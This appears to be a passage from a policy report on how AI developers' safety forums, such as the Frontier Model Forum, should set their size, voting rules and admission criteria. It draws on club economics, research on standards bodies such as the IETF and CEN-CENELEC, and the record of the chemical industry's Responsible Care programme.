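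A careful security chief who faces a 45% chance of a leak may delay the warning until the company has repaired its own model, or remove the details that would let others reproduce the attack. Either choice protects the secret but makes the warning less useful. If the sender can tell which companies' models share the weakness, warning only those companies would limit the risk.

### How large should a club be?

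In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, Buchanan (1965) asked how many people should share something like a swimming pool. Each family that joins reduces the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club reaches its best size when the saving from one more member equals the loss from the extra crowding.

Suppose a forum's members split a fixed annual budget of $3 million equally, and each newcomer costs every existing member $20,000 a year through slower meetings and a greater risk of leaks. A seventh member would save each of the first six about $71,000, so they should welcome it. A twelfth would save each of the others about $23,000, which is still worthwhile, but a thirteenth would save only $19,000, so the forum should stop at twelve. If each newcomer instead cost every existing member $100,000, the members would be indifferent to a sixth and would refuse a seventh.

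The Forum's finances do not follow this pattern. If it charges a flat fee of about $500,000, as its income suggests, a new member increases the budget without reducing what the others pay. The fee is also trivial for Google or Microsoft, so saving on it is unlikely to decide whom such companies admit. How a new member would help or harm the Forum matters more.

Whether more members slow a forum depends on what it produces. Buchanan observed that if an extra person can enjoy something without leaving less for anyone else, any club of limited size is too small. A thousand companies can read a published brief on testing without inconveniencing the six that wrote it. But each new recipient of confidential warnings adds to the risk of a leak, so the channel for them quickly becomes too large. A forum that offers both to the same members will be the wrong size for at least one of the two, which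 is one argument for membership tiers.

### Who does the work?

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) addresses a different difficulty, that people may fail to act even when they all want the same thing. It concerns collective goods, which are benefits that a group cannot withhold from a member who contributed nothing. Olson's basic condition is that a member will provide the good alone if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *V* is the total benefit to the group, *F* is that member's share of the benefit, and *C* is the cost.

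Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and is worth $12 million to the industry. A developer that receives a quarter of the benefit gains $3 million, so it would commission the test even if nobody helped. If twenty developers share the benefit equally, each gains $600,000 and none will pay for the test alone. Somebody has to find the others, persuade them and collect the money, and this takes more work as the group grows. In a very large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and Olson thought such a group would do nothing without separate rewards or penalties for individual members.

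Small groups can also do too little testing, because the developer that pays will stop when further testing costs more than its own share of the benefit, even if the others would gain from more. The companies with the most at stake also carry most of the burden, while the rest wait for the results. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of their alliances.

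Frontier developers fit Olson's most favourable case when it comes to funding, since any of the Forum's larger members could easily pay for the whole organisation. Getting members to be candid is harder. A company that reports a flaw in its own safeguards uses its engineers' time and risks embarrassment, while its competitors get much of the benefit. In a group of six, the other five will notice if one company never sends a warning, and can complain or send less in return. In a group of thirty, the others may not notice for years. A forum can reduce this difference by telling members how many warnings each company has sent. Olson accepted that a group could publicise its members' contributions this way, but he knew of none that had done much else to make each member's part more noticeable.

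He also cited the sociologist John James, who found that in a large bank, committees that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. Subcommittees of the US Senate averaged 5.4 members and those of the House 7.8. The Forum's six members put it in a similar range, but these figures do not show that small size made the committees effective. The bank's secretary said that it deliberately kept committees small when it wanted action and made them larger when it wanted opinions. A. Paul Hare tested the effect of size more directly in controlled experiments, in which groups of five boys generally performed better than groups of twelve. The result may not carry over to companies, whose representatives have to consult their legal departments.

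### What newcomers bring

Buchanan and Tullock proposed that a group should keep growing as long as the harm from leaving outsiders out outweighs the extra time and effort needed to reach decisions with them. In AI safety, that harm could be large.

The first consideration is how many developers a forum covers. Someone seeking to build a biological weapon needs only one model that will help, so the public's safety may depend more on the worst safeguards than on the average. Of the 12 developers that Epoch AI counted above the European Union's computing threshold, at most six can belong to the Forum, so at least half are outside its warning channel. Adding the developer with the weakest safeguards, even if its lawyers slowed the Forum's decisions, might therefore protect the public more than adding the best-run company.

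A forum with more members should also notice new threats sooner, by the same arithmetic as for leaks. If each company has a 10% chance of spotting a new kind of attack in a given week, the chance that at least one does is 47% with six companies and 96% with thirty. The average wait falls from about two weeks to about one. These figures again assume that the companies' chances are independent. Six companies that use similar monitoring on similar customers will tend to miss the same attacks, so a seventh with unusual customers could add more than several that resemble the existing members.

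How much expertise a forum gains by adding members depends on how rare the skill is. If three companies in ten employ a suitable specialist, a group of six has an 88% chance of including at least one, so adding members helps little. If only one company in twenty does, the chance is 26% for six companies and 79% for thirty. But expertise is the weakest argument for a large membership, because a forum can also invite specialists without making their employers members, as the Frontier Model Forum does in its biology work.

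The danger that outsiders will undercut a costly rule is a much stronger reason to want more members. Olson distinguished groups by what they are trying to obtain. A lobby for lower taxes welcomes every newcomer, because one firm's tax cut takes nothing from another. A cartel that limits output to keep prices high needs practically every firm in the market to take part, because a single firm outside it can expand and take its customers. The same companies can belong to both kinds of group at once, depending on the subject.

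Most of a safety forum's work resembles a lobby's. Companies that share a test lose little if a competitor stays away, and a body that writes open technical standards gains from every firm that adopts them. The Agentic AI Foundation, for example, issued a press release in October 2026 celebrating that it had passed 300 members in less than a year. An agreement to delay models for extra testing is closer to a cartel, at least economically, because a developer that does not wait can take the others' customers.

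When a rule needs every company to sign, each company knows this and can demand weaker terms in return for its signature. Broad membership is therefore most valuable in the negotiations that are slowest. Olson noted that this is less of a problem when an outsider's costs rise steeply as it expands, because it cannot take the whole market. A developer short of computing power might be in that position, since it could not serve all its rivals' customers. The others could then go ahead without it for a while.

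If the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI adopt expensive rules, only competitors that join will have to follow them. According to Stan, the companies first wanted federal oversight, which could have bound their competitors as well. As a private body, the Authority will have to persuade them to join.

### Broad or deep?

Political scientists have asked whether an agreement with more members must also demand less of them. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) advise founders to begin with the states that most want to cooperate, and to admit others as they become willing to meet the same standard.

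To illustrate the reasoning with developers instead of states, suppose eleven companies disagree over how long to test a model before release. The least cautious wants one week, the next wants two, and so on up to eleven. If they all vote by simple majority on a single period for everyone, the middle company's choice of six weeks wins. If the five most cautious form their own club, the middle choice among them is nine weeks. The smaller club is deeper, meaning that its members promise more.

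Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that this result depends on requiring every member to do the same thing. He noted that, oddly, such a rule would let the keenest members comply while doing less than they would have done alone. In the example, the two companies that wanted ten and eleven weeks could drop to nine.

The comparison changes if the agreement sets a minimum testing period instead of a single period. Without any agreement, the eleven companies would test for 66 weeks in total. A nine-week minimum for the five most cautious companies raises the total to 69, because only two of them have to test for longer. A six-week minimum for all eleven raises it to 81. The broad agreement therefore produces more testing despite its shorter minimum, provided that the reluctant companies sign it. In a voluntary forum, they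 may not. Gilligan made the same objection to voting models of treaties, since a state that loses the vote can stay out.

His own model gives each member a different duty. One state drafts a treaty that offers every other state just enough to make it sign. In one of his examples, four countries would each emit one unit of pollution if left alone, and a fifth would emit two, for a total of six. The table shows what happens with and without the fifth country.

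| Country | Emissions under a treaty of all five | Emissions under a treaty of the first four |
|---|---|---|
| The country that drafts the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the next three | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| The heavy polluter | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Admitting the heavy polluter makes the next three countries cut more. They benefit from the polluter's own reduction, so the drafter can ask them for deeper cuts and they will still sign. Only the drafter cuts slightly less. In this example, the broader treaty also requires deeper cuts from most members, even though the newcomer is the least willing to cooperate.

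Gilligan acknowledges limits to this result. The heavy polluter would do better outside the treaty, enjoying cleaner air through the others' efforts. It signs because the model requires every invited country to accept before any treaty can take effect, so it cannot stay out and still benefit. AI companies face no such requirement. The result also does not apply where members need a single policy, such as the European Union's common currency, which Gilligan gives as an example.

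Some safety work needs a standard that every company shares. A scale for rating jailbreaks is of little use if each company adjusts it, so a forum that admits more companies may have to accept a cruder scale. Testing duties can vary more easily between members, so a forum could require more of the companies with the most capable models, much as California's law requires more of the largest developers.

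Giving members different duties may preserve an agreement's depth, but it is unlikely to save time. In Gilligan's model, bargaining causes no delay because the countries know each other's preferences and accept the first proposal. But frontier developers keep their costs and unreleased models secret. Thirty companies negotiating a separate set of duties for each have far more to argue about than thirty voting on one number, and each has a motive to ask for a lighter burden.

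Research on trade agreements offers a way to reconcile the two positions. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off between the number of members and the depth of an agreement appears when a group of states makes its first agreement, because a large group starts with more varied preferences. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. Researchers also need to define depth clearly. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, which examines the world trade system, separates what members promise on paper from how much they actually cooperate, and focuses on the cooperation. A safety forum could likewise adopt a strict document that engineers don't follow.

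If the pattern in trade carries over, a few developers could write a first standard quickly, without negotiating every sentence with thirty companies, and admit others once the text is ready to sign. But the newcomers would be accepting rules that their competitors wrote, and the newcomers whose participation matters most could insist on renegotiating those rules.

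## What do the records of standards bodies show about voting rules and delay?

If every member has a veto, simple arithmetic suggests that thirty companies could need almost two years to agree on something that six would settle in two months. Technical standards bodies are the best place to check this, because they have spent decades getting rival companies to agree on documents worth a lot of money, and some do it in public. Few use a pure veto. Most have a procedure between unanimity and a simple majority, and its details determine who can delay a proposal.

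### Who can block, and for how long

Under unanimity, one member can stop a proposal indefinitely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, aims for consensus instead. It defines this as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Each qualification narrows the right to block. A company that objects once and then drops it has not sustained its opposition, and a quarrel over wording is not a substantial issue. One company is rarely an important part of an industry, though it might be if it were the only maker of some component. The committee has to hear objections and try to resolve them, but it can proceed without resolving them all.

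ISO also holds ballots. A draft international standard passes if two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Opponents with just over a quarter of the votes can therefore block a draft, but only until the next ballot. Each ballot takes about three months, so the delay can still be long.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards behind the internet, has no formal members and avoids deciding by vote. A working group needs "rough consensus", as judged by its chair. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that the chair should check whether the group has dealt with every technical objection, rather than simply count heads. People in a meeting may hum for or against an idea, but only to start a discussion. One person with a good unanswered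 objection can block a draft until the group has considered the objection and decided that it can live with the problem. A steering group of about twenty people then reviews the document and asks the whole organisation for comments. Objectors can appeal, which takes time but gives them no veto.

Lazy consensus treats silence as assent, so the burden is on whoever objects. At the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that oversees open-source software projects, a contributor can announce a plan and go ahead if nobody objects, usually within 72 hours. One person can still veto a change to the code, but only by giving a technical reason. Lazy consensus is very quick for routine matters, but it works badly if members need longer than the deadline to decide their position, as a company with a cautious legal department might.

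| Rule | What it takes to pass | Who can block | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member agrees | Any member | Indefinitely |
| Consensus (ISO's definition) | General agreement, after an effort to resolve objections | An important part of the industry, on a substantial issue | As long as it keeps up its opposition |
| Rough consensus | The group has dealt with every objection | Anyone with an unanswered technical objection | Until the group answers it |
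| Two-thirds ballot | Two thirds vote in favour | Just over a third of the voters | Until the next ballot |
| Lazy consensus | Nobody objects before the deadline | Anyone who objects in time | Until discussion settles the objection |

### What slowed the internet's standards

The IETF does most of its work on public mailing lists, so researchers can date almost every step. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Simcoe used these records to find out why the IETF had become slower. He followed 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups received between 1993 and 2003. The drafts that became standards took 774 days on average, or just over two years.

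During that decade the internet changed from a research network into a business. People from private companies made up about half of IETF participants in 1993 and more than 80 per cent by 2001. Simcoe measured this change in each working group with his "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of e-mail domains on the group's mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations in the year before the draft was submitted. A high percentage suggests that the group's technology is close to the market, where a company may already have built a product around one design and would lose money if the group chose another.

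Commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as harder technology or a disorganised chair. Those problems should delay all of a group's documents, so Simcoe compared two kinds that go through the same process, often in the same working group. Standards tell developers exactly how to build something. Informational and experimental documents carry no IETF endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe looked at whether the gap in delay between the two kinds widened as groups became more commercial.

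Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points, which added roughly eight months of deliberation. Other versions of the comparison gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point, or about five months to a year in total. The effect was strongest in areas such as applications, where companies were releasing new products, and weaker for the basic protocols that the IETF had settled before the commercial boom.

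Standards with an author from a university or a non-profit took about five months longer, on the same kind of comparison. Simcoe's explanation is that these authors have less to trade. A company active in several markets can give way on one standard in return for support on another, but a professor who cares about a single protocol can't.

Commercial conflict explains only part of the slowdown. Standards took 49 days longer each year, but documents without endorsement, which companies had little reason to fight over, also took 31 days longer. The remaining 18 days, just over a third of the yearly increase for standards, may reflect conflict. A second estimate compares the eight months with the total rise over ten years, about 490 days, and gives a share of about half. Together the two estimates suggest that conflict accounts for between a third and a half of the slowdown.

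Growth may explain some of the rest. The number of drafts in Simcoe's sample rose from 58 in 1993 to 379 in 2001, and every draft that a working group approved had to pass through the same small steering group. But that is an effect of workload more than of the number of people who must agree. Simcoe did not estimate how a working group's size affected its speed, so his results don't show how much headcount matters.

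His theoretical model suggests that larger committees are not necessarily slower. In the model, each member has its own design, designs improve over time, and every member has to accept the winner. Some waiting is worthwhile because a better design may turn up. The committee waits too long only if the winner gains something that the losers don't and can't easily compensate them. Adding members can lengthen or shorten the delay. Suppose that having its own design chosen is worth an extra $30 million to a company. With three equally strong members, holding out for another round gives each a one-in-three chance of that gain, worth $10 million on average. With ten equally strong members, the chance is worth only $3 million, so each has less reason to hold out.

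### Waiting as a contest

Companies sometimes can't compromise. Combining parts of two incompatible designs may produce something useless, and competition law can make it risky to pay a rival to give way. Farrell and Simcoe (2012), in *Choosing the rules for consensus standardization*, treat this as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. If the company with the better proposal also gains more from winning, it will wait longer, so the better proposal tends to win even though nobody else can judge its quality.

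In an invented example, two developers want a forum to adopt different formats for reporting test results. Each would save between $0 and $12 million if the forum chose that developer's format, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only its own figure. Every month without a common format costs each of them $1 million. In the standard solution to such a contest, a developer that would save *v* million dollars holds out for −*v* − 12 ln(1 − *v*/12) months. That is about two weeks for savings of $3 million, ten weeks for $6 million, and more than seven months for $9 million.

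On average, the contest lasts two months and the winning format saves its owner $8 million. Choosing the format by coin toss on the first day would have reduced the average saving to $6 million, but it would also have avoided the $4 million that the two companies together lose by waiting, so they would have been better off.

Counting the public's interest can reverse this result. Suppose the public gains $3 million for every $1 million that the winner saves. The better choice is then worth $8 million more in total. If each month of delay costs the public $1 million, waiting costs everyone $6 million and is worth it. If each month costs the public $3 million, waiting costs everyone $10 million and the forum should toss the coin. A forum can therefore justify a long argument over a document that will last for years, but hardly over a response to an attack already under way.

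Farrell and Simcoe found that either method can be the better one, and that a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is best. This party can let the weakest proposals drop out early, before much is lost to delay, and then choose among the rest. This should work best when some proposals are clearly poor and the others are similar in quality, because a wrong choice among them does little harm. In the example above, where every value is equally likely, a fixed deadline followed by a coin toss only gives a result between the two extremes.

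They also found that companies may work harder on their proposals if they have less of a vested interest in winning. A bigger prize would normally encourage more effort, but a company with a large vested interest can win by stubbornness. When companies have less to gain from being stubborn, the quality of their proposals matters more. A safety forum could reduce vested interests by asking an outside laboratory to write a common test, so that no member has to defeat a rival's version.

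This all depends on companies gaining more from better formats. A developer might hold out for a poor format just because its software already uses it, and that format would then win.

### Why nobody can simply compare the rules

*The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2007) suggests that ranking standards bodies' speed by their voting rules would be misleading. The study covers the bylaws and patent policies of several dozen bodies. Bodies that were friendlier to the owners of a technology also demanded fewer concessions from them, such as cheap patent licences, and tended to receive higher-quality standards. Bodies that insisted on royalty-free licences were less likely to make members disclose their patents.

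An earlier model by Lerner and Tirole explains the pattern. The owner of a strong technology can take it to a friendly body, because buyers will trust the result anyway. The owner of a weaker one needs a stricter body's approval to convince buyers, and has to offer more in return. Each body's rules therefore come as a package, and companies choose the package that suits them. A body with majority voting may be fast because of its voting rule, or because companies took only easy questions there. Simcoe's study avoids this problem by following one organisation whose decision rule stayed much the same while the commercial stakes rose, so it can't show what effect a different rule would have had.

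He did suspect that speed conflicts with openness and consensus, and thought this might explain why consortia organised by a few large companies, such as the one behind Bluetooth, were becoming more popular. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar structure.

### Europe's late AI standards

Two private European standards bodies have changed their procedure to write AI standards faster. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, and companies can show that they comply by following European standards. The European Commission asked the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed that date.

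Their joint committee on AI brought together more than 300 experts from 24 countries at its May 2025 meeting, and national committees involved over 1,000 more, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Yet the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Part of the explanation is that many of the people who joined had never drafted a standard before, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025) adds that experts on such committees are used to choosing their own topics and working at their own pace, whereas here the Commission set both the topics and the deadline.

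Companies and consultancies supplied 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members, according to a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reported in Kroet (2025), *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Simcoe's results suggest that disagreements among these commercial members may have added to the delay, although nobody has measured this.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two exceptional measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025. First, a small drafting group of experts who were already active would finish the six most delayed drafts before the full working groups saw them for final comments. Second, a draft that passed its public enquiry, where national standards bodies comment and vote, could skip the formal vote that normally follows.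 The committee would deal with any remaining comments in the next version. The boards hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

Some of the people writing the standards objected strongly. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that leaders of several projects wrote to the two bodies, arguing that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke internal rules and the basic principles of standardisation. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) says that committee members warned of serious unintended consequences. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that the committee's chair responded to these concerns with a plan that took them into account while still carrying out the measures.

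The first standard to go through the new procedure covered quality management, the internal systems a company uses to control how it builds and maintains its products. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on October 14, 2025, but the draft failed its public enquiry in January 2026, where it needed approval from national bodies. ETUC reported in February that the draft had too little support, both by number of national members and by population, and that it attracted 1,288 comments.

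Because the enquiry failed, the draft could not skip the formal vote. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), its catalogue entry for the standard, records that the vote closed on June 11, 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to July 12 and its entry into force to October 14, exactly one year after the working group agreed unanimously.

Neither of the exceptional measures seems to have sped up this standard. The working group had already finished its text when the boards created the drafting group, and the option to skip the formal vote applied only to drafts that most national bodies already supported. Strict time limits for resolving comments, which the committee introduced in November 2025, may have helped more. The editors and experts worked through 1,288 comments and got the text to a formal vote in under five months.

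The evidence on the other drafts is more encouraging but less complete. In December 2025, ETUC reported that work on two standards covering human oversight, accuracy and related matters was speeding up significantly. The working group on risk management, which had faced more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions, finished its draft that month. As of February, though, the drafts on bias and data quality were not due to reach the Commission until June, and any public enquiry would come after that.

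The private committee's delay in preparing standards also contributed to a delay in public regulation. A European Union regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, and its opening text lists the delayed preparation of standards as one of the reasons (European Union, 2026). The new date for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

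The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that some academics urged the Commission to issue its own "common specifications", which companies could follow where standards were missing. The Commission would then be the neutral party that breaks the deadlock, and experts on a committee would gain less by holding out if they believed it would act. The academics' reason, however, was that they wanted a more open process, and openness is still disputed. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

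### How steel producers packed a vote

Majority voting avoids many of these delays, but it creates a different problem if anyone can join. The best-known example is a dispute at the National Fire Protection Association, a private American body whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it considered allowing builders to run electrical wiring through plastic conduit as well as steel. A technical panel had approved the change, which then needed only a simple majority vote of the members at the annual meeting.

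Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and others in the steel industry recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. One recruit was the wife of a sales director. At the meeting, the steel group's leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued under antitrust law. The steel producers relied on a doctrine that protects companies when they lobby governments. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court decided that the doctrine did not protect them, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the outcome. A jury had awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, tripled under antitrust law.

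A higher voting threshold would have made the change easier to block. If all the recruits voted as instructed, about 70 per cent of the other voters supported the change and only 164 opposed it. Under a two-thirds rule, the steel producers would have needed 32 recruits to defeat it. Supermajority rules protect an organisation against people who pack a meeting to pass a proposal, but they help people who want to block one. The makeup of the membership can matter as much as the threshold. In Spulber's model of standards bodies, the relative numbers of producers, suppliers, distributors and inventors affect how much voting power each group has.

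Rough consensus protects against packed meetings better than voting does. Resnick argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus if the hundred came only to repeat an objection the group has already answered. The fire association now uses a simpler defence and lets people vote at the meeting only if they have been members for at least 180 days. Other bodies reserve board seats for particular classes of member.

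### What carries over to a small board

Packed meetings pose little risk to a forum like the Frontier Model Forum, because each company has only one director and can't enrol its sales staff. However, it could face delays like those in the European case. Experts from the member companies do the Forum's detailed work and can agree quickly among themselves, but their employers' lawyers and executives then have to approve the result, much as the national bodies did. An objection at that stage can add months.

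Simcoe's findings apply more directly, since every member of the board represents a commercial interest. They suggest that the subject of a document predicts its delay better than the number of companies involved. A brief that explains a term doesn't put any company at a disadvantage, but a common test that makes one company's model look worse than its rivals' could cause a long dispute, even among six companies. The IETF avoided such disputes by publishing some contested ideas without endorsing them, so that people could try them out first. The Forum has done something similar by calling several briefs "preliminary" and releasing its jailbreak scale for comment before anyone relies on it.

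Rough consensus would be harder to copy. An IETF chair can overrule one stubborn participant because there are many others, and because anyone can read the mailing list and check that the group dealt with the objection. A Forum chair would have to overrule a company that may supply a sixth of the Forum's income, in a meeting with private minutes. The company might end up with a veto in practice, or the other five might outvote it and call the result consensus.

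A neutral tie-breaker would be much easier to adopt. Six companies can split three to three, and the executive director's vote, if he still has one, would break the tie. Farrell and Simcoe's result suggests that such a vote is useful even if the director knows less about the subject than the companies do, as long as they accept him as neutral.

Standards bodies differ most from safety forums in what happens after a decision. A company that ignores an internet standard makes products that don't work with anyone else's, so it has a strong reason to comply. A developer that ignores a safety standard may lose nothing, and may even get its model to market sooner. A standards body can therefore overrule a member and usually still expect it to follow the standard. A safety forum that overrules a member on something costly may reach a quick decision that the member then ignores.

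## Who is let in, and what do admission rules change?

A forum has less need to overrule its members if it admits only companies that already do most of what it asks. But strict admission leaves out developers whose models may need the most attention. Lax admission brings in more developers but risks adverse selection, because companies with poor practices gain the most from the respectability of membership and so may be the most eager to join. AI forums are too new to show which risk is greater, but the chemical and nuclear industries have had very different admission rules for decades.

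### What the Frontier Model Forum asks for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out what an applicant has to do, which comes to five conditions.

1. It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale.
2. It must acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
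3. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review may delay or suspend a release.
4. It must show that it supports safety research, including tests by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society.
5. It must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and to helping fund its safety work for at least three years.

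A company can meet the third condition by showing that its safety reviews could delay a release, even if they never have. This still seems the most demanding condition, because it gives reviewers some power over a product. All the conditions concern documents, procedures and money more than results. None of them limits how easily outsiders can jailbreak a model, for example, which helps explain how some members' models can be much easier to jailbreak than others.

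If the annual fee is about $500,000, as the Forum's income suggests, the three-year funding commitment costs about $1.5 million, which any company able to train a frontier model can afford. The commitment's main effect is probably to discourage companies from joining just for a press release.

The "or" in the first condition lets a company qualify by deploying models that somebody else built, and both Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. When Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum said members had to be building toward frontier models or deploying them, so an applicant did not need a finished frontier model.

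The founders began with a narrower rule. According to a copy of the founding text on Longterm Wiki, membership was open to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models, meaning models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, the rule would have covered very few companies, and a model would have stopped qualifying as soon as a better one appeared. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported that the founders were calling on other companies to join, which makes such a narrow rule odd. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* noted that Meta was missing from the launch.

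### A threshold that moves without a vote

Under the current definition, a model only has to outperform models that have been in wide use for at least a year. A hypothetical example with a single benchmark shows how the threshold changes.

| Model | In wide use from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | 60 |
| B | July 2025 | 70 |
| C | January 2026 | 80 |
| D | July 2026 | 90 |

In December 2026, only A and B have been in wide use for a year, so a model has to score more than 70 to qualify. A newcomer's model that scores 75 qualifies, even though D is far ahead of it. In January 2027, C has also been in wide use for a year, so the threshold rises to 80. The newcomer's model no longer qualifies, although the rule has not changed. In effect, a developer qualifies as long as it is less than a year behind the leader.

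The permitted gap stays at one year however fast the industry moves. If the leaders start gaining 40 points a year instead of 20, a follower can be 40 points behind and still qualify. If progress stops, the rule becomes oddly strict. Once D has been in wide use for a year and nobody has beaten it, it is the only frontier model left, and a rival that scores 89 doesn't qualify.

The definition leaves room for argument over which tests to use. The Frontier Model Forum has not published a list, and a company on the borderline will prefer the tests it does well on. The Forum accepts assessments of high-risk capabilities as well as ordinary benchmarks, so a model that is mediocre at most tasks but unusually good at virology could qualify. That makes sense for a body concerned with biological weapons. "Widely deployed" is also vague. A developer that releases its best model only to selected customers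 does not raise the threshold for anyone else.

These criteria apply when a company is admitted. The Forum has published no procedure for checking whether members still meet them. The condition about ability refers to expertise and resources, which a company could keep for years after its models had fallen behind.

### Who is outside

The Forum has admitted nobody since Amazon and Meta, so its membership has stayed at six for two and a half years. Non-members include xAI, Elon Musk's company, which some reports now call SpaceXAI; Mistral in France; Cohere in Canada; and the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The Forum has not announced rejecting any of them.

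xAI is the most surprising absence. It publishes a frontier AI framework, and its version of December 2025 cited the Forum's best practices, such as its advice on red teaming, among the standards it refers to (xAI (2025)). A newer version took effect on June 30, 2026 (xAI (2026)). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists xAI with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have published and updated fuller frameworks. It criticises the frameworks in general because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. On published guidelines, then, xAI resembles the members. Whether it would satisfy the other conditions is unclear, and it has given no public reason for staying out.

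Mistral and Cohere have not explained their absence either. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write everyone's rules, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He did not present this as a reason for avoiding the Forum.

Admitting Chinese developers would be awkward even if they wanted to join. The Forum's members have used its channel to compare evidence of copying by Chinese competitors, and Meserole told Congress that DeepSeek has been accused of such copying. A DeepSeek representative in the channel would see the evidence that members were collecting about the company. Members would also need to know what export-control law lets them share. This does not show that a Chinese developer has ever applied.

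### What the chemical industry learned about lax admission

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme provides the best evidence on what happens when a club asks for commitments but does little to check them. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Trade associations usually hesitate to regulate their own members because doing so may drive them away. Nash explains that the associations that do regulate their members tend to represent industries the public considers unsafe or lacking in self-control.

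The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Like most of the Frontier Model Forum's criteria, the codes specified procedures rather than results. For example, a code might require a company to keep reducing its waste without setting an amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Over the programme's first decade, the association required no outside checks and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

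King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used a US government register of toxic emissions covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because some chemicals are thousands of times more harmful than others, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that a company has to report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what its size and type of product would predict.

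Members polluted more than comparable companies. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. (To measure how well known each company was, King and Lenox asked business students whether they recognised it.)

King and Lenox's study shows that a lax club contained a disproportionate number of poor performers, but it is weaker evidence of adverse selection, meaning that the laxity attracted them. The association dates to 1872, and many of its 1990 members had presumably joined for its lobbying, long before Responsible Care existed. Companies that joined or left after 1990 differed little from those already inside, and King and Lenox did not find dirty companies rushing to join or clean ones leaving.

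More worryingly, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members in King and Lenox's main comparison. The difference disappeared when they compared each company only with its own record, but that test was weak because few companies changed membership status during the period. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did not make members improve faster. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the decade, and non-members accounted for the faster decline after 1990. Members may have shown less improvement because they reported their pollution more honestly or had fewer cheap improvements left to make.

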